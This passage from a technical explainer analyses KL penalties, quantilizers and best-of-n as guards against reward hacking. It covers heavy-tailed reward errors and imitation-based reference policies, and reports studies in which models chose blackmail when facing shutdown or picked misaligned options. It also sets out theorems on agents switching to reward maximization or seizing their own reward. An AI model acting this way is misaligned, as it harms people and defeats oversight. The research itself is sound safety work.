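Making an event a million times rarer, from one in a million to one in a trillion, cuts a quantilizer's limit on its probability by a factor of a million. The same change only halves the limit under a KL budget, which depends on the logarithm of the rarity. This matters for the argument that drastic acts are safe to ignore because they make up a tiny share of human writing. Under a quantilizer, an estimate of that share could be off by a factor of ten and further rarity would still make up for it. Under a KL budget of 10 nats, even an act with a one-in-a-trillion share is not rare enough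 to ignore safely.

These figures are worst cases, and a policy whose KL divergence comes from fluent, helpful answers will stay far below them. But the KL-penalized optimum approaches the worst case when the event is an exploit with a very large proxy reward and β is set to use the whole KL budget. This is a problem even at small budgets when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size.

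### Rewards with a limited range

The KL penalty does cap the ratio if the reward has a limited range. Z is at least exp(lowest reward/β), so if the lowest and highest possible rewards differ by Δ, no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(Δ/β). A KL-penalized optimum then has the same kind of bound on hidden harm as a quantilizer with q = exp(−Δ/β).

How useful the bound is depends on β. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two language models on mathematics problems using four values of β, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

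| β | Cap on the probability ratio | Limit for a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.00027% |
| 0.3 | 28 | 0.0028% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | none |

The cap is usually far above the largest ratio the policy can reach. If a share s of the reference policy's outputs earns the top reward, Z is at least s times the largest factor, so no ratio can exceed 1/s. For example, if the reference model already solves half its problems, no output can become more than twice as likely, whatever β is. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses the exact version of this cap for rewards between 0 and 1, which is exp(1/β)/Z.

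With a pass-or-fail reward and a β close to zero, the optimal policy is the reference policy with all failures removed. Korbak and colleagues describe the same construction for a chatbot that must never curse, in which sentences without curses keep their original probabilities, apart from rescaling. The optimal policy is a quantilizer whose q equals the reference policy's pass rate. It shares the quantilizer's weakness on hard tasks, because an output that passes by cheating has its probability scaled up by the same factor as one that passes honestly.

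Suppose the reference policy passes a test honestly once in a billion attempts and by cheating once in a million. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy cheats about 2 percent of the time and almost always fails otherwise. At β = 0.05, it cheats 99.7 percent of the time, even though no reward exceeds 1. So a small reward range helps mostly where honest success is already common.

Learned reward models usually have no fixed range. Aminian and colleagues point out that the range over all texts of bounded length is finite, since there are only finitely many such texts. But the maximum may come from a text that nobody has scored, so developers cannot determine it from their data.

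### Best-of-n is the nearer relative

Many developers use best-of-n instead of reinforcement learning, which means drawing n answers from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n is much closer to a quantilizer than a KL-penalized optimum is, because it has a ratio cap of n whatever the rewards are. An answer can win only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its reference probability.

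In the three-outcome example, best-of-100 produces the exploit 0.01 percent of the time for any R above 1, the same rate as the quantilizer with q = 1 percent. But the best-of-100 winner comes from the top 1 percent of answers only about 63 percent of the time, because sometimes no draw lands there. The quantilizer has a higher expected score for the same cap, as the theorem implies.

The KL of best-of-n follows from a short calculation when there are no ties. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of reference answers that score no higher. Under the reference policy, u is spread evenly. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the probability ratio at rank u. The average of ln u under that density is −1/n, so

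KL = ln n + (n−1)(−1/n) = ln n − (n−1)/n

For n = 100 the formula gives 3.6 nats, about one nat less than a quantilizer with the same cap. Later proofs showed that the formula is an upper bound, though earlier papers treated it as exact in every case. In the three-outcome example, where many answers tie, best-of-100 has a KL of only 2.3 nats. When the formula gives 10 nats, n is about 60,000, and best-of-n can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most about 6 percent.

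Best-of-n also maximizes a KL-penalized objective. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind show that the matching reward is the log of the answer's rank, plus a small correction for ties, with β equal to 1/(n−1). This reward explains the difference in safety because the log rank cannot exceed 0. The median answer has a log rank of −0.69, an answer at the 99th percentile has −0.01, and the best possible answer has 0, so an exploit that the proxy scores at 10 million gains only 0.01 over an answer at the 99th percentile. Very bad answers have log ranks far below zero. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these features make their reward harder to hack than an ordinary one. Replacing raw scores with ranks gives KL-regularized training much of a quantilizer's safety, provided the ranks are still computed against the original reference policy.

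That proviso is easily lost when best-of-n is repeated, because taking the best of n draws from a best-of-n policy is the same as taking the best of n² draws from the original. Sessa and colleagues use this deliberately to avoid drawing large batches. They train a model to imitate best-of-2 of an anchor policy, replace the anchor with the trained model, and repeat. Twenty rounds of perfect imitation would equal best-of-1,048,576. Each round at most doubles any output's probability, but twenty rounds raise the cap to about a million times the original probability, so a one-in-a-million exploit could appear in most outputs.

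Best-of-n's restraint means it earns less proxy reward. With R = 10 and a KL of 2.3 nats, the tilted policy earns an average of about 2.2 in the three-outcome example, and best-of-100 earns 1.0. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives a milder example with three possible outputs, where best-of-n falls well short of the optimal trade-off between reward and KL until n is about 50. The paper treats the shortfall as a defect and proposes soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As n grows, this converges on the exponential tilt. That is an improvement if the reward is reliable, but if it isn't, the missing proxy reward may be exactly what best-of-n would have earned from exploits it failed to find.

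### What training reaches in practice

Computing the exponential tilt directly is impractical for a language model because Z is a sum over every possible text. Training instead uses reinforcement learning, which only moves the model towards the tilt in small steps. Korbak and colleagues add that the network may have no parameter values that reproduce the optimum exactly.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward available at each KL on a safety task and a summarization task. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), stayed substantially below this limit, while best-of-n came close. A policy that gets less reward for its KL isn't necessarily safer, though, because some of its KL may come from changes that nobody asked for.

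The penalty may also fail because of how it is coded. Shah and colleagues show that two ways of adding it, which look equivalent, have different effects. The KL changes during training because the log ratio of each sampled output changes and because the model samples a different mix of outputs. If programmers subtract the log ratio from the reward, training accounts for the change in the mix, and the penalty matches the formula. If they add the log ratio directly to the loss (the quantity that training minimizes), training accounts only for the change in each output's log ratio. That change averages exactly zero over the model's outputs, because raising some probabilities lowers others by the same total, so the penalty has no effect on average even if β is 1.

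GRPO's usual implementation adds a different estimate of the KL to the loss. It pushes the model back towards the reference, and training was stable in experiments by Shah and colleagues, but it uses a biased gradient and does not optimize the stated objective. The results above about the exponential tilt therefore apply only loosely to such a run.

Limited sampling can make trained models safer than the exact formula predicts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the tilt by reweighting 8,192 responses per prompt, sampled from the reference policy. No response can become more than 8,192 times as likely as it was under that policy, so the exploit in the three-outcome example would appear less than 1 percent of the time at R = 10, compared with 99.7 percent under the exact formula. Reinforcement learning is similarly limited at the start of training. Over the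 two million episodes that Ziegler and colleagues used, a one-in-a-million exploit would turn up about twice if its probability never changed, with a 14 percent chance of never turning up.

This kind of protection weakens as training continues. Once training has sampled and rewarded an exploit, the policy becomes more likely to sample it again and can move towards the optimum. A run a hundred times longer would almost certainly find the exploit, even with the same β.

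## Can a policy stay close in KL and still exploit a flawed reward?

A policy can stay within a tiny KL of its reference and still earn an enormous proxy reward if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves. The paper also proves that light-tailed errors can be harmless if they are independent of output quality. Long tasks add another problem, because small changes in an agent's actions can lead it into very different situations.

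### Light tails and heavy tails

A reward's tail is the chance that an output of the reference policy scores above a high threshold t. As t grows, a light tail shrinks at least as fast as some decaying exponential in t, while a heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential. The normal distribution has a light tail, and financial returns are a standard example of a heavy one.

A proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and an error. When two heavy-tailed quantities add up to something very large, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. So if the error has a much heavier tail than the true reward, an output with an extreme proxy reward almost certainly has an extreme error and an ordinary true reward.

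### Ten points of reward for a hundredth of a nat

Suppose the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. Its average score is 2, and one output in 100 million scores above 10,000. Now build a new policy that scores above 10,000 one time in 1,000, by scaling up all of those outputs equally and scaling everything else down slightly. The high scores add at least 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 to the average. (They add about 20, because the average score among them is 20,000.) The KL divergence is

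0.001 × ln(0.001/0.00000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99999999)

which is 0.0115 − 0.0010, or about 0.01 nats.

In general, the construction raises the chance of scoring above t to c/t, which adds roughly c or more to the average score at any large t. The KL divergence this requires depends on the tail of the reward distribution, as shown below for c = 10.

| Reference policy's chance of scoring above t | KL at t = 10,000 (nats) | KL at t = 1,000,000 (nats) |
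|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy) | 0.011 | 0.00015 |
| e^(−√t) (heavy) | 0.092 | 0.0099 |
| e^(−t) (light) | 10 | 10 |
| Normal, roughly e^(−t²/2) (light) | 50,000 | 5 million |

With a heavy tail, the KL divergence needed falls towards zero as t grows. So for any target score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the score within the limit. This can't happen with light tails. If the reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K), by an argument in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. At 0.01 nats, the increase is at most about 0.14 standard deviations.

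Raising β does not help when the reward is heavy-tailed. For any M, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL below ε, so its penalized objective is above M − βε. The objective therefore has no maximum at any β, and the exponential tilt does not exist because its normalizing constant Z is infinite.

The result also applies to language models. A language model adds each token to the ones before it, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues show that the model can therefore reproduce any such reweighting of whole texts by adjusting its token probabilities, with no extra KL.

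The average true reward barely changes, because 999 outputs in 1,000 are still ordinary. More exactly, if the true reward has a light tail, its average approaches the reference policy's average as the KL approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the proxy reward grows without limit but the true reward does not improve.

For an agent, the result can be worse than no gain. Its high-scoring outputs have become 100,000 times more likely, so a harmful act among them that it would have taken once in 100 million tasks now happens once in 1,000. The claim that true reward holds steady assumes that true reward has a light tail, so it fails if a single rare act can do enormous damage.

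### When a weaker penalty helps

Kwa and colleagues also proved a result in the penalty's favor. The average true reward of the best penalized policy grows without limit as β approaches zero if the true reward and the error both have light tails, they are independent (the error in an output's score doesn't depend on how good the output is), and the true reward has no upper bound.

For example, suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, both with mean 0, and that their variances are 1 and 4. Because the score is their sum, the tilt splits into one factor for each, and each factor shifts only its own distribution. At β = 0.5, the average true reward rises by 2, the average error rises by 8, and the KL is 10 nats. Error accounts for four fifths of the gain in score, but the true reward still improves. Halving β would double the gain in true reward and quadruple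 the KL.

A second pair of theorems covers an agent that picks at random among outputs scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. In the table below, the true reward has variance 1 and is independent of the error.

| Share of outputs the agent keeps | True gain if the error is normal with variance 1 | True gain if the error has a 1/t² tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.02 |

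With the heavy-tailed error, stricter selection makes the chosen outputs worse, until they are no better than the reference policy's average. The quantilizer still caps probability ratios, but selection no longer brings any benefit to offset the risk.

Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to defend. Kwa and colleagues write that real reward models seem to violate it, and they give an example in which the score is correct on average at every level of true reward. The true reward is normal with a variance of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 for outputs within one standard deviation of the average, and zero for all others. The highest scores then go almost entirely to ordinary outputs with lucky errors, so even the strictest threshold cannot select outstanding ones. (The paper gives the limiting true reward as 0. It is actually 1, because the selected outputs crowd towards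 the top of the ordinary range, but the point stands.)

The one-in-a-million exploit from the last section also breaks independence. Its proxy reward was capped at 10, so the tail was light, but its true reward was always zero. The best penalized policy at β = 0.5 still chose it almost every time. So a light tail protects the designers only if errors that raise the proxy reward are not concentrated on bad outputs.

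### Tests on real reward models

Rewards over texts of limited length have a finite range, so strictly speaking no language model's reward has a heavy tail. In practice, the tail counts as heavy if it follows a heavy-tailed curve up to very large scores. Kwa and colleagues looked for this in two openly available reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat.

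They checked the scores for a heavy tail in two ways. The first plots the sorted scores against those expected from a normal or exponential distribution, so a heavy tail makes the curve bend sharply upward. The second, the Hill estimator, uses only the highest scores to estimate how fast the tail falls. If the tail is heavy, the estimate should settle as more scores are included.

Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normal, and the Hill estimate did not stabilize. The small model's scores on random strings also looked normal. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous because of one outlier, but random strings are a poor substitute for a reference policy's output.

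Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings with accelerated coordinate gradient, a technique for attacking chatbots that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise a score. After 1,000 rounds, the best string scored about 2.24. Its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340, so a policy that wrote it 1 percent of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL of 0.01 × (1,340 − 4.6), or about 13 nats. The average reward would rise by only about 0.026. The subtraction printed in the paper gives 0.019, but the higher figure is consistent with an average score of −0.33 for Llama's own texts. For the same KL, a quantilizer could sample only from the best one in 630,000 of Llama's texts, which would raise the average reward far more.

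These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for the two models tested, but they do not rule out rare exploits. A sample of 16,000 texts would probably miss an exploit that occurs once in a million. The search also ignored how probable each string was. The best string had a negative log-probability of about 10 nats per token, roughly what random typing would have, so the result is weak evidence about fluent texts that are rare but not extremely improbable. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

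Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) faced the same obstacle in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They note that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially to test remedies.

### What training would actually find

The theorems show that bad policies exist, but they don't show that training reaches them. In the worked example, a run of two million episodes would have about a 2 percent chance of producing even one output that scores above 10,000, unless the policy had already started to shift towards such outputs.

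The low-KL policies are also only one of many families of policies with high rewards. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed β will more likely raise the reward and the KL together, which could also raise the true reward. They worry more about runs that hold the KL to a target, as some of Ziegler's did. Their toy model has an AI that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme each hack is. More extreme hacks raise the average reward a great deal, but to stay within its KL limit the AI must either hack less often or give up some quality. Once most of the reward comes from hacks, giving up quality lowers its reward less.

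The simplest remedy is a reward that has an upper limit or is designed to have a light tail. Researchers training agents on Atari games have long clipped each change in score to between −1 and 1. As the last section showed, a limited reward range also caps the probability ratios of the penalized optimum. But clipping can introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which should be rewarded by its profit. If its designers clip the reward, a large loss and a ruinous one get the same reward once both are beyond the limit.

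Another approach is to train the reward model to give low scores to unfamiliar answers. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares policies trained with and without the KL penalty. The penalized policy did much better with an ordinary reward model, but the unpenalized policy did better with a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic. This suggests that the penalty partly substitutes for a reward model that handles unfamiliar text well, and that it can hold back training when the reward model already does.

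Designers can also replace KL with a divergence that penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average probability ratio under the new policy, minus 1. In the worked example, one output in 1,000 has a ratio of 100,000, so the χ² divergence is about 100, although the KL is only 0.01 nats. If t rises to a million, the KL falls almost to zero but the χ² divergence stays at 100.

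Zhang and colleagues prove that capping the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 (order 2 corresponds to χ²) limits how far the average proxy reward can rise. The theorem covers reward tails such as e^(−√t), but not power laws such as 1/t². Under an order-2 cap, the optimal policy drops every output whose reward is below a cutoff and scales up the probabilities of the others in proportion to how far their reward exceeds it, whereas the KL-penalized optimum scales probabilities exponentially with reward. The theorem does not guarantee a better true reward. In their own experiments, with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with direct attacks on reward models, higher-order penalties kept the proxy closer to the true reward than KL did.

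### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a policy can act much like the reference at each step and still end up in very different states. In one of their examples, a policy controls the insulin of a simulated diabetes patient. The true reward is the patient's health, but the proxy mainly counts the cost of insulin. At each step, a policy trained on the proxy is slightly more likely than the reference to give a little less insulin. Over time, this takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

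Suppose that at each step an agent has a 1 percent chance of moving from a good state to a bad one, from which it cannot return. A new policy doubles that chance to 2 percent. The KL at each step is only 0.004 nats, but the chance of being in the bad state after 50 steps rises from about 40 percent to 64 percent.

The KL over all 50 steps is about 0.12 nats, so a strict budget on the whole episode would still limit such changes. The environment responds to an action the same way whichever policy chose it, so the episode's KL is the sum of the KLs of its actions, and the KL between the distributions of situations reached cannot exceed that sum. A penalty with a fixed β is weaker than a budget. The agent incurs the penalty for the slip once, but if the proxy overrates the bad state, it collects the extra reward at every step it spends there, so in a long enough task the extra reward outweighs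 the penalty at any β.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a general version of this for penalties on the difference between two policies' actions, measured by KL, χ² or any similar divergence and scaled in any way. For each penalty, they construct an environment where the proxy is correlated with the true reward, but some policy scores higher than the reference on the penalized objective and lower on the true reward.

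For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, staying close in token choices is the same as staying close in the texts it reaches, because each text can arise from only one sequence of tokens. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to stop being true as language models hold longer conversations and use tools. For example, an agent can delete a database through many sequences of commands, and each might be only slightly more likely than before.

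### Penalizing the situations a policy reaches

They instead penalize the χ² divergence between the new policy's occupancy measure and the reference policy's. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps usually counting for less.

They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Away from those situations, the two rewards may differ by any amount. If we measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations of each reward, then

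true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) )

Suppose r is 0.9, the χ² divergence is 1, and the policy's proxy reward is 0.8 standard deviations above the reference's. The true reward must then have risen by at least 0.4 standard deviations. If r is only 0.5, the lower bound is −0.13, so the policy may be worse than the reference.

The exploit from the last section shows what the χ² term adds. When its reward was 7 and β was 0.5, the KL-penalized optimum chose it 42 percent of the time, with a KL of 5.4 nats. The χ² divergence of that policy is about 180,000, far more than any proxy gain in that example could offset.

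The bound applies only if the policy never enters a situation that the reference never enters, and the designers have to know r. In some environments, no policy makes the right-hand side positive, even though better policies exist.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method, ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization), in five settings. Occupancy measures have no simple formula, so ORPO trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's behavior from the reference policy's and uses its output to estimate the probability ratios. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength for four of the settings. Higher is better.

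| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the policies ended up far worse than the reference. In the traffic task, the self-driving cars blocked the highway on-ramps because that raised the average speed of the other cars. The KL penalty on actions prevented these failures, but it gave almost no improvement on the pandemic task and none on the insulin task.

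Most of the benefit on insulin came from comparing occupancy rather than from χ², since a KL penalty on occupancy did nearly as well (−48.9). In the fifth setting, a chatbot, the true reward was 16.4 for the reference, 16.8 with the KL penalty and 16.9 with χ². The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread across the KL runs. Kwa and colleagues note that a KL penalty on occupancy measures has the same weakness against heavy tails.

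Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, note that the ORPO experiments chose the penalty strength using the true reward, which designers could not do in practice. They also found that ORPO's policies still visited some situations that the reference policy never reached. In theory the penalty for such visits is infinite, but the second network had too little training to estimate the ratios correctly. Training it for longer greatly reduced these visits.

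Their method trains the policy against the worst reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy. Its objective is close to ORPO's, with a χ² penalty that grows as r falls. Across the five settings, it did better than ORPO under the worst-case reward and stayed competitive on the true reward. However, the worst-case figures leave out any run that entered a situation the reference policy never reached, since the reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

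Liu and colleagues detected no such visits by any policy in the pandemic and insulin tasks. They suspect the second network is the cause, since it may have had too little training or may be unable to detect such rare events. They leave a more reliable method for future work.

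## Is a model of human text a safe policy to stay close to?

A KL budget only keeps a policy near its reference, so it gives no protection in situations where the reference would blackmail someone. The safety argument's first premise is that the reference would hardly ever do such things, because it learned by imitating people. But people write about many things they would almost never do. And even an ideal imitator of careful people gives some probability to things that none of them would do.

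### People write about more than they do

People write about crime far more than they commit it. Web text contains thrillers, court reports, boasts about fraud and tips for getting away with it, as well as the ordinary emails and manuals that the safety argument is based on.

Whether a model of human text is safe to stay close to depends on how often texts that begin like the current prompt go on to include drastic acts. Suppose an AI reading a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the same engineer is having an affair. Few office memos begin like this, but thrillers do, and in a thriller blackmail is a natural next scene.

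Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail in fictional scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. They considered whether reward training had encouraged the behavior by mistake, but they now think the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In an unfamiliar setting with tools, the model fell back on its pretraining prior, which it had probably learned partly from science fiction about AI.

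Two of their tests support this explanation. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. They also trained a model on invented documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks did not undo the improvement from such documents.

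Still, 19 percent is far more often than "rarely". If a reference policy blackmails 19 percent of the time on some prompt, a policy that always blackmails on that prompt can have a KL divergence from it of only ln(1/0.19), or about 1.7 nats.

Reference policies have usually also had supervised fine-tuning, which can lower these rates further. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant turned down similar temptations, but misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of chats, in which the assistant advised users who faced dilemmas themselves, worked at least as well.

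A low rate of misbehavior on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios like the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Tests can also miss rare acts, just as they can miss rare exploits. If testers see no blackmail in 1,000 trials, the reference model's true rate could still be about 0.3 percent. A policy that always blackmails would then be only 5.8 nats from the reference.

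### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of pretraining text more directly. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They removed most discussion of AI from one version's data. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

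They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. One action was always misaligned but useful to the AI, such as making a successor model loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered only one of the two sets of questions, the one drawn mostly from articles and blog posts. The other set came from textbooks.

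| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped even on the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. They also helped more than removing the bad examples. After identical fine-tuning, and with a prompt telling both models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples still chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text.

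These percentages overstate how often the models would misbehave on their own, because the test offers the misaligned action as one of two options. The models were also small, and the researchers did not test whether the effect persists after reinforcement learning.

The result partly supports the safety argument, since developers can make the pretraining prior safer with a modest amount of text. But ordinary web text doesn't make the prior safe by default, at least where the text is about AI, and this weakens the argument.

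Later experiments found the improvement fragile. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used an invented shipping business in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs. The researchers trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules, even when another crew is cheaper. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

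The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, to favor the cheaper crew over the charter, and repeated the fine-tuning. This model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a team that only chatted with the model would have missed the change.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a different model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percent after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 percent after reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning. Most of these results come from a single training run in one simple invented setting. Baines and colleagues used public methods and expect that large developers have better ones.

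According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of such documents tend to disappear during training for reasoning, with no clear gains on more realistic tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. This was meant to stop reward hacking from making the model misbehave more broadly, but it did not.

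### An imitator is not the people it imitates

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024; Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) that the reference would be a problem even if careful people had written all the training text. Developers want the policy to stay close to those people, but they can only keep it close to a model of them.

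If two towns are each a mile from a third, they are at most two miles apart. Ordinary distances satisfy this rule, called the triangle inequality, but KL divergence does not. The paper proves this with a coin example.

If a trusted coin never lands heads and an imitator of it lands heads with probability 0.5 percent, the KL from the trusted coin to the imitator, KL(trusted‖imitator), is only 0.005 nats. A trained policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL from the imitator, but its KL from the trusted coin, KL(policy‖trusted), is infinite because the policy sometimes produces heads and the trusted coin never does.

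The direction of the divergence explains this. Imitation training reduces KL(trusted‖imitator), which is large if the imitator rules out something people do, but small if it assigns a little probability to something they never do. The KL penalty uses KL(policy‖imitator), so the policy can exploit that small probability. A policy that lands heads every time has a KL divergence of only ln 200, or 5.3 nats, from the imitator.

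### Why an ideal imitator leaves room for reward maximizing

Cohen and colleagues prove that in new situations even an ideal imitator cannot reduce those added probabilities to almost nothing, so a better imitator would not solve the problem there.

Their imitator is Bayesian. It gives a weight to each of many hypotheses about how the demonstrators (the people it imitates) behave, and updates the weights as it observes their behavior. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. In the version they study, called Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and a program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simple explanations start with much more weight than complicated ones.

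The theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before, such as the first time the agent's next action would probably send an email to the White House. The proof has five steps.

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrators, and add an instruction to switch to a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward once E happens. Call the length of the extra code Δ bits. It has to describe E and the reward, search for a plan, and specify how good the plan must be.
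2. Because the altered program is at most Δ bits longer, its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Since E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions so far. No amount of data about the demonstrators has changed their relative weights.
4. The same is true of every program. So when E happens, at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's total weight is on programs that predict the demonstrators will now start maximizing reward.
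5. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward maximizer gives it. No log ratio exceeds Δ × ln 2, so the maximizer's KL from the imitator is at most about 0.69Δ nats. (The theorem as printed divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound.)

The bound doesn't depend on how the demonstrators behave, so it holds even if they would never seek reward in this way. It also doesn't depend on how long the agent acts after E. The agent can follow the imitator exactly until something new happens, which uses none of its KL budget, and then use the whole budget to switch to seeking reward.

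Cohen and colleagues are especially concerned about an agent that can take control of its own reward and set it to the maximum from then on. They describe a plausible setting in which only strategies that do this earn nearly the maximum reward permanently. A KL limit would then have to rule those strategies out, and the theorem gives a level above which the limit cannot do so.

This level could be high in practice. A budget of 10 nats covers only about 14 bits of extra code, too few to describe a planning algorithm. If the extra code took 100 bytes, the bound would be about 555 nats, far more than developers usually allow for one answer. But an agent that averages 0.01 nats per token would use 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens, so the theorem is more worrying for long-running agents.

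Replacing KL with a stricter divergence, as in the last section, would not help, because Step 5 limits the probability ratio of every course of action, not only the average log ratio. A quantilizer that uses the imitator as its base distribution could therefore follow the same plan if its q were 2^(−Δ) or less. Looser measures are worse. Cohen and colleagues show that if designers limit the total variation distance (how much probability has moved), only the reward-optimal actions become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which the reference gives zero probability.

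Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, so no real system uses it. The paper defends it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. It also cites an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. If that is right, the problem may persist as models become better predictors.

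Some readers of the paper objected that an agent faces the same difficulty with rewards. If it can work out what will earn reward in a new situation, it can presumably also work out what normal behavior looks like there. Others replied that people can judge results well beyond what they know how to do. They can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it.

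The agent in the theorem also has the advantage of observing its rewards, whereas nobody tells it what the demonstrators would have done. It still has to predict which actions will earn those rewards.

### Why more data helps so slowly

Training on more human behavior brings the imitator closer to the demonstrators, but the amount of data affects the bound only through Δ. With more data, more of the simple events will already have happened, so the agent has to wait for an event that takes more code to describe, which raises Δ.

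That increase is extremely slow. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the time elapsed. Their proof uses the fact that every time step is new when it arrives, and some later steps are very easy to describe. After a trillion steps, for example, step 10¹³ is still to come, and describing it takes hardly more code than describing step 10⁶.

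The proposition covers an unlimited future, so it doesn't show that a simple new event will occur in any particular month of an agent's work. Experience suggests that such events are common, though. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite their developers' enormous datasets.

### A teacher who says nothing

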